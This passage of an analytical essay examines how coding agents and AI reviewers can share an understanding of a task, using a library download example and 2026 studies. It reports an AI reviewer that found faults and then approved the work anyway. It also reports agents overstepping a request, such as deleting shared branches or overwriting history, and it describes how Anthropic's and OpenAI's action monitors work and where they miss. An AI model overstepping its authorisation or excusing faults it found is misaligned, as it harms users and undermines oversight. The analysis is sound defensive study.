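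*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents' pull requests were merged under different reviewers. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The study attributes the gap partly to noisy comments. It used keywords to class comments as useful or not. Of the 98 pull requests closed without merging after automated review alone, 60.2% had fewer than about a third of their comments classed as useful. The study did not calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, so it can't show whether the unmerged ones received noisier comments.

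The gap in merge rates has other possible explanations. People may comment mainly on changes they already want and leave the rest to automatic tools. A good reviewer would also lower the merge rate by finding serious defects. Some of the automated reviewers were not AI models of the kind discussed here. GitHub's security scanner was involved in 36 of the 98 closed cases, more than any other automated reviewer.

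A rejected pull request is weak evidence that the agent failed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* In 35.7% of them, the agent's work had a visible problem, such as a failed test. Another 31.2% were rejected because of the project's workflow, for instance because another change had replaced this one or nobody had followed it up. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. When a project rejects a pull request because it no longer needs the change, the agent and the reviewer may still have understood the task the same way.

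The topics of review comments differ only slightly between merged and rejected pull requests. Haider and Zimmermann found that 6.5% of comments on rejected pull requests were about tests, compared with 5.4% on merged ones. For documentation, the figures were 10.1% on rejected pull requests and 13.0% on merged ones. They suggest that reviewers ask for better documentation once they are satisfied with the logic. With 12 themes compared, some of the differences could be due to chance.

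The studies by Duma, Gong, Chowdhury, Peralta and Haider and their colleagues all use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Their agreement on the general picture is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across five separate samples would be, and any quirk in how AIDev identifies agents affects all five studies.

Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% show no sign that anyone asked for a revision or corrected the code before merging. Where people did step in, they usually dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions. The maintainers who judged test-passing changes in METR's study had similar complaints. The 79.1% include changes that needed no correction and changes with defects that nobody noticed, and the two look the same in the record. For the same reason, no acceptance rate can measure recall. In the set model, the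 reviewer that copied the agent's frame made only correct comments, so developers with good judgement would have accepted all of them, but it left 2.5 of the three defects in the work.

Missed defects show up only when someone has to fix them later. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI has seen fewer merged pull requests that need a follow-up bug fix, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

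## Ways for agent and reviewer to agree on the task, and how well they have worked

If the library's agent and reviewer had worked from the same written description of what the librarian wanted, the reviewer would not have objected to the missing loans. Software engineers developed ways to produce such a description in the 1970s and 1980s, when people did both the work and the reviewing, and AI companies and researchers published several more in 2026. Hardly any tests of these methods separate the benefit of agreeing on the task from the benefit of better models or extra work.

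### Two procedures from before AI

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how small teams at IBM inspected a program's design and later its code. A design inspection began with an overview meeting, whose listed aims were communication and education. The participants then each studied the design alone and met again to look for errors. At that second meeting, the programmer who would write the code usually explained how he would implement the design, so the designer, who was present, could hear a misreading before any code existed.

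The overview took little time. At Fagan's rates for systems software, 1,000 lines would need 2 hours of overview, 10 hours of preparation and just under 8 hours of inspection. In one insurance company's program, 46 errors per thousand lines had come to light by the end of its first six months in use, and inspections had found 38 of them. About half of the 38 were logic errors, and most of those were things the design had left out. These figures cover the whole procedure, so they can't show what the overview contributed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study by Votta raised doubts about the inspection meeting, because people discovered most defects while preparing alone, but the study did not test the overview.

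In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) blamed several failures of ordinary reviews on the human reviewers' unfamiliarity with some of the design's goals and constraints. Most reviewers had such gaps, and anyone with only a vague idea of the goals could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. In the new procedure, which the US Naval Research Laboratory used on flight software for a Navy aircraft, the designers wrote out the assumptions behind each part of the program. They then asked the reviewers questions that required studying the design, and the reviewers had to justify accepting a decision as well as rejecting one.

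One function in the flight software reported whether the system was in a given mode. Its list of assumptions included that a change of mode takes no time. If that assumption were missing, a human reviewer should ask what the function returns during a change. Parnas and Weiss add that people who can't program can still check such lists. The librarian, who couldn't judge the agent's code, could read a list of columns and notice the staff notes. The evidence for the procedure is the designers' own report of good results over several years.

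### A contract before any code

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which an agent and its reviewer negotiate a contract before the agent starts work. The system builds whole applications, using Claude to plan, build and review them.

The user types a request of one to four sentences, and the planner expands it into a product specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would affect everything the agent builds on it. The agent works in stages called sprints, each devoted to one feature. Before coding each sprint, it writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify success. The reviewer checks whether this is the right thing to build and responds in the same file or a new one. They go back and forth until they agree.

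After the agent has built the feature, the reviewer opens the running application and clicks through it as a user would. It grades the sprint on four criteria, including functionality and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the agent receives detailed feedback. The contracts could be long. For a program for making video games, the contract for the level editor sprint had 27 criteria.

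The engineer also gave the one-sentence request for the game maker to an agent working alone. Its program looked plausible, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a game that the engineer could play, although one wall was too high to jump over. The full system's run cost more than 20 times as much as the solo run.

No run isolated the effect of the contract. The full system also had a planner, a reviewer that tested the running program, rounds of repair and a much larger budget, and any of these could explain why the game worked. Measuring the contract's effect would require a run that kept all of these and removed only the negotiation.

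Later changes to the system don't settle the question either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and with them the contracts, and had the reviewer check the work at the end instead of after each sprint. The new version built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the agent worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The contracts were not essential for that task with that model. But the model, the sprints and the timing of the review all changed together, and nobody reported a run of Opus 4.6 with the contracts left in. The agent and the reviewer also still shared the planner's specification, which the reviewer used to object that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

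A contract does not ensure that the reviewer enforces it. In early runs, the reviewer found real faults, then convinced itself they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read the reviewer's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. The grading became reasonable only after several rounds of this. A clearer contract would probably not have helped, because the reviewer had already recognised the faults.

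In an earlier experiment by the same engineer, the agent and the reviewer both received four criteria for good web design. The agent's first drafts, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than those of a model without the criteria. This suggests that shared criteria can help by themselves, and it fits the set model's prediction that telling the agent the right requirements in advance prevents defects. However, the engineer was the only judge, and the criteria contained design advice as well as a standard for acceptance, so the advice may explain some of the improvement.

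Another weakness of the procedure is that a model writes the specification. The request for the game maker mentioned a level editor, a sprite editor (for drawing the characters), behaviours for the characters and a test mode. The planner turned this into 16 features, including sound effects, links for sharing games and an AI tool for drawing characters. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for ways to add AI, so these additions were welcome. Another user might not have wanted them, but the reviewer would still have failed an agent that left them out.

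### Review against a fixed specification

A specification can also limit what the reviewer may ask for. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* tested this in a project where AI models helped write Python libraries that need no outside packages. At first the reviewers saw the diff but no fixed specification, and they suggested changes in behaviour that went beyond the project's scope. When the project made these changes, its libraries sometimes did better on internal tests but became less compatible with the original libraries. The project then froze the specification. Reviewers could report a violation of a clause or a problem with code quality but could no longer suggest new behaviour. Any doubts about the specification went to the developer.

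| Result per module in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) | Without a fixed specification | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from reviewers | 19–34 | 4–5 |
| Comments serious enough to block the work | 7 | 0–1 |
| Change in compatibility with the original library | −5.5 percentage points | 0 |

Comments fell partly because the new rule banned a class of them. The compatibility result is better evidence, because the original library's behaviour is a standard that neither the agent nor the reviewer chose. It suggests that the specification stopped reviewers from causing damage, but doesn't show whether they found more of the real defects. Reviewers raised no concerns about the specification, either because it was sound or because they did not question it. A fixed requirement does not prevent every false alarm, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that models often reject correct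 code even when given the requirement.

Someone also has to make sure that the specification contains everything needed to pass the check. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build programs from scratch, uses AI reviewers for this. One compares the hidden tests with the original program but doesn't see the specification. Another compares the tests with the specification but doesn't see the original program, so it can't fill a gap in the text with something it read in the code. This second review would probably have caught the Pylint tests that depended on an unmentioned function name. After agents have attempted the task, a reviewer examines each failed test to decide whether the agent or the test was at fault, which can reveal faults that are hard to see just by reading.

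### Asking the user before starting

Several groups now train or test agents to ask about gaps in a request. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent plays a freelancer who questions a simulated client before building the software. Its instructions are to inspect the existing code first, raise one topic at a time, offer reasonable options and avoid asking for facts it already has. They also include a warning that the code's current behavior is evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants. The library's agent made the mistake of treating it as proof when it copied the columns of the staff export.

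*ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven agents on ambiguous coding requests. It scores how many of the missing requirements an agent uncovers and penalises redundant questions because they waste the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better questions about incomplete software tasks. These papers concern the agent's understanding of the task and do not measure what a separate reviewer does with the answers.

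Good questions can even create a task-frame mismatch. If the library's agent had not asked about books still on loan, it might have included them, and the reviewer would have had no objection. A procedure for asking questions therefore needs to record the answers where the reviewer will read them.

Users may be most willing to correct an agent when it shows them a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This suggests that a plan is a good place to show users the agent's assumptions, though the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans also contain more to disagree with.

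### Reviews before a plan and before a report

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes OpenAI's Codex agent stop and check its understanding at fixed points during research tasks, such as running experiments and comparing methods. The system, described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, has three kinds of review.

- An ambiguity review starts when the agent has read a plan it intends to carry out. It checks whether the plan and the request specify the objective, the measure of success, the permitted changes and the conditions for acceptance. If an important choice is open, the agent must ask the user before doing any work that depends on it.
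- An adjustment review compares what the agent did with the original plan. It takes place before the agent reports back, if a tool has failed, the agent has changed its approach in an important way, or it has recorded a serious ambiguity.
- A result review checks whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions. Carrying out a plan triggers it, as does a recorded limitation of the results. So do 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of work, unless the user has changed these settings.

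The agent must inspect evidence in each review before it records a verdict. In the second and third reviews, it must look at the code and the records of what ran rather than rely on a summary or a successful command. Codex carries out the reviews itself, in the conversation where it did the work. This avoids a mismatch between agent and reviewer, but it doesn't correct the agent's misreadings or its leniency towards its own work.

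The researchers recreated five problems that others had documented in automated research, and ran Codex on each, once with the system and once without it. In one task, Codex had to choose a cut-off for a classifier, and the plan did not say whether accuracy or recall mattered more. A cut-off of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 70% and a recall of 100%. A cut-off of 0.7 raised accuracy to 80% but lowered recall to 33%. Without the system, Codex assumed that accuracy mattered more and chose 0.7. With the system, it asked the user, who happened to choose accuracy too. If the classifier had been screening for a disease, however, missing two thirds of the cases would probably have been unacceptable.

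In all five cases, Codex raised the problem with the user only when it ran with the system. In one case, Codex with the system traced a higher score to validation data that had leaked into training. The test covered only five known problems with one run each, so it can't show how often the system would find a new problem or interrupt the user for no reason.

A separate test of the method for organising evidence is more informative on both points. The method is an ordinary program that groups related requests, actions and results and links them to their sources. Three models judged whether each case contained a decision that the user should know about. In some cases, the researchers had deleted requirements from the task documents, such as how to score unanswered questions, but the code still followed them. Other cases came from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one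 of the agent's decisions, and the models saw only what came before the objection. The figures below give the result with the raw material first, then with the organised evidence.

| Model | Incomplete documents flagged | False alarms on documents | Problem sessions flagged | False alarms on sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% → 76% | 28% → 22% | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 76% → 84% | 22% → 20% | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
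| GLM-5.3 | 70% → 80% | 24% → 16% | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

Since detection rose while false alarms fell, the organised evidence seems to have improved the ability to tell which cases needed flagging, not just the readiness to flag. Half of the test cases contained a decision worth raising. If only one real session in ten did, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag about 5 sessions in 100 and wrongly flag about 14, so nearly three quarters of its alerts would be unnecessary. Sun, Yan and colleagues ran this test on material from work already under way or finished, so the figures don't directly measure a review that takes place before a plan.

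### Showing people the requirements and assumptions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested whether people judge an agent's work better when they can see how it understood the task. The agent answered questions by browsing the web. The ordinary interface listed its steps with screenshots. The new one also showed the question's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. For example, one question didn't specify a dog's breed, and the interface showed that the agent had assumed the most common one.

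Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, which the researchers treat as no meaningful change. People found errors about 15% faster, but with so few participants, the margin of error includes no difference. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is more worrying, though the lower end of its margin of error is also close to zero.

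The design of the interface may explain the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement with a green check. One participant accepted an answer after noting that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Someone who checks only whether these are reasonable will miss an error in the result.

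These participants were people, and an AI reviewer may respond differently. It won't tire of a long list, but the experiments with false assurances suggest that it may also stop checking a requirement once it reads that the agent has met it.

### Reviewers that check actions against the request

Some AI reviewers judge an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic and OpenAI both use these reviewers to replace most of the permission requests that coding agents used to send to people. The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a narrower question than in code review. The answer still depends on how the reviewer understands the request, above all its scope.

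In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent begins to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only those on their own machine. The reviewer blocks this because it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool calls' results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Without the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions than with any other combination Anthropic tried, but it also blocked things the user had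 plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, but they are among the few that vary whether a reviewer can see the request. They suggest that seeing the request mainly helps a reviewer avoid false alarms.

In tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, the reviewer saw that a user had said "clean up the PR" and took this as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

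OpenAI's reviewer is given more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. The two companies used different test cases, so comparing their figures can't show which reviewer is better informed. In OpenAI's tests, more capable models were better at recognising both the risk and the user's intention.

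A person isn't necessarily a better judge than an AI reviewer. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests, and 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. But their refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% during long sessions, so a procedure that sends every small question to the user may get careless answers.

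Reviewers that check an agent's actions would not have helped the librarian, because adding staff notes to a file that members can download is an ordinary edit. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't examine edits inside the project's own folder, and OpenAI's considers only actions that cross a boundary.

### Four choices behind each procedure

These procedures differ in who writes the task description, when they write it, how much of the agent's reasoning the reviewer sees, and who settles disagreements between agent and reviewer.

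| Procedure | Who writes the frame | When | What the reviewer sees of the agent's reasoning | Who settles disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnas and Weiss | The designers | Before the code | Written assumptions | Designer and human reviewer, in a small meeting |
| Anthropic's contract | The planner, then agent and reviewer | Before each sprint | The agent's proposal | The two models, until they agree |
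| *Stdlib or Third-Party?* | The project, in a fixed specification | Before the review | None needed, as it judges the diff | The developer, on doubts about the specification |
| Sun, Yan and colleagues | The user and the plan | Before a plan and before a report | Everything, because the agent reviews itself | The user |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The researchers, from the agent's reasoning | After the work | The agent's steps, requirements and assumptions | The person judging the answer |
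| Anthropic's review of actions | The user, in messages | Before each risky action | None | The reviewer, then the user after repeated refusals |
| OpenAI's review of actions | The user, in messages, plus a security policy | Before each boundary-crossing action | Updates the agent showed the user | The reviewer, though the user can usually override it once |

An early agreement can prevent defects, but it can go out of date. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that people often changed their idea of a correct answer while the agent was working. If the librarian decides halfway through that she wants current loans after all, a reviewer using the original contract will object when the agent does as she asks. The contract therefore needs a way to record later instructions.

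The evidence on showing reviewers the agent's reasoning seems to conflict. Anthropic's reviewer of actions did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool results, but code reviewers in the trajectory experiment found more problems when they could read the messages. The two jobs differ, because only the user can authorise an action, so the agent's account adds little except persuasion, while a code reviewer can learn from the agent's messages what the code should do and then test it. The messages in the trajectory experiment also included the user's request, which Anthropic's reviewer had in all but one version.

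When two models settle a disagreement between themselves, the result may only show which one gave way. In the experiments with false accusations, agents often accepted mistaken criticism, so an agent might drop a correct requirement because the reviewer objected to it. Neither model has authority over what the librarian wants, so if her words leave a question open, only she can answer it.

### A contract for the library request

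A contract for the library request would fit on half a page. It would begin by quoting the librarian's request, "Add a button to the loans page so members can download their loan history," and then her three answers. The agent would then list what it intends to deliver, where each item comes from and how to check it.

| The agent's proposal | Where it comes from | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The file lists returned books only | Librarian's answer | A test member with three returned books and one on loan gets three rows |
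| The change adds no new packages | Librarian's answer | The project's list of packages stays the same |
| Polish titles display correctly at the front desk | Librarian's answer | Open a file that includes *Chłopi* in the front desk's spreadsheet program |
| The file has the same columns as the staff export | Agent's guess | Compare the two files |

The reviewer reads the request and the answers, then the proposal. It has no reason to ask for current loans, because the first line shows that the librarian excluded them. It should object to the last line, because nothing she said supports it. It should also ask the agent to name the columns, because "the same columns as the staff export" would mean little to her. The agent rewrites the line as a question: "Should the file show the title, author, date borrowed, date returned and staff notes?" The librarian sees that the list includes staff notes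 and says no.

The agent and reviewer add the librarian's answer to the contract before the agent writes any code. The agent then leaves out the staff notes. It may still get the text encoding wrong, but the reviewer now has a specific test for that. If the reviewer can't use the front-desk computer, it should mark the test as not done and leave it to the librarian, who had already said she would try the file there. The agent saying that the titles display correctly would not count as a test result.

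In this example, the contract prevents one defect, gives the reviewer a way to catch another and removes the false alarm, but it requires one more question to the librarian. This outcome depends on the agent admitting that it guessed the columns, or on the reviewer noticing. If the agent had listed the columns as a requirement and the reviewer had not objected, both would have worked from a contract that required the staff notes to be in the file.

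### When both sides agree on the wrong thing

The main objection to a joint contract is that the agent and the reviewer may share a mistake. Writing it into the contract makes it part of the agreed task, and the reviewer loses any chance it had of catching the mistake by reading the request differently.

The reply is that agreement between the two models should not be enough. Each has to check every line against the user's own words and return any unsupported line to the user as a question. If this reveals one of the two requirements that the agent missed in the set model, the work has two defects instead of three, and an average of 1.5 remain after review, compared with 2.5 when the two models merely agree with each other.

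This works only if the contract keeps the user's original words. Anthropic ran into this problem with agents that delegate part of a job to other agents. The second agent's reviewer sees the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. A contract that replaced the librarian's request with the agent's summary would hide the same kind of error.

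The order in which a reviewer reads the user's request and the agent's proposal may also matter. A reviewer that reads the proposal first may find it reasonable. It could instead write a short list of requirements from the request before reading the proposal. Differences between the list and the proposal would show where the request can be read in two ways, and the user could clarify those points before the work starts. None of the studies here has tested this method, which would be less useful the more often the two models misread a request in the same way.

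Checking against the user's words also can't reveal a requirement that the words don't suggest. The AI reviewers that missed the medical coding rule would probably have approved a contract that left it out too. To catch the omission, someone who knew the rule would have had to read the contract.
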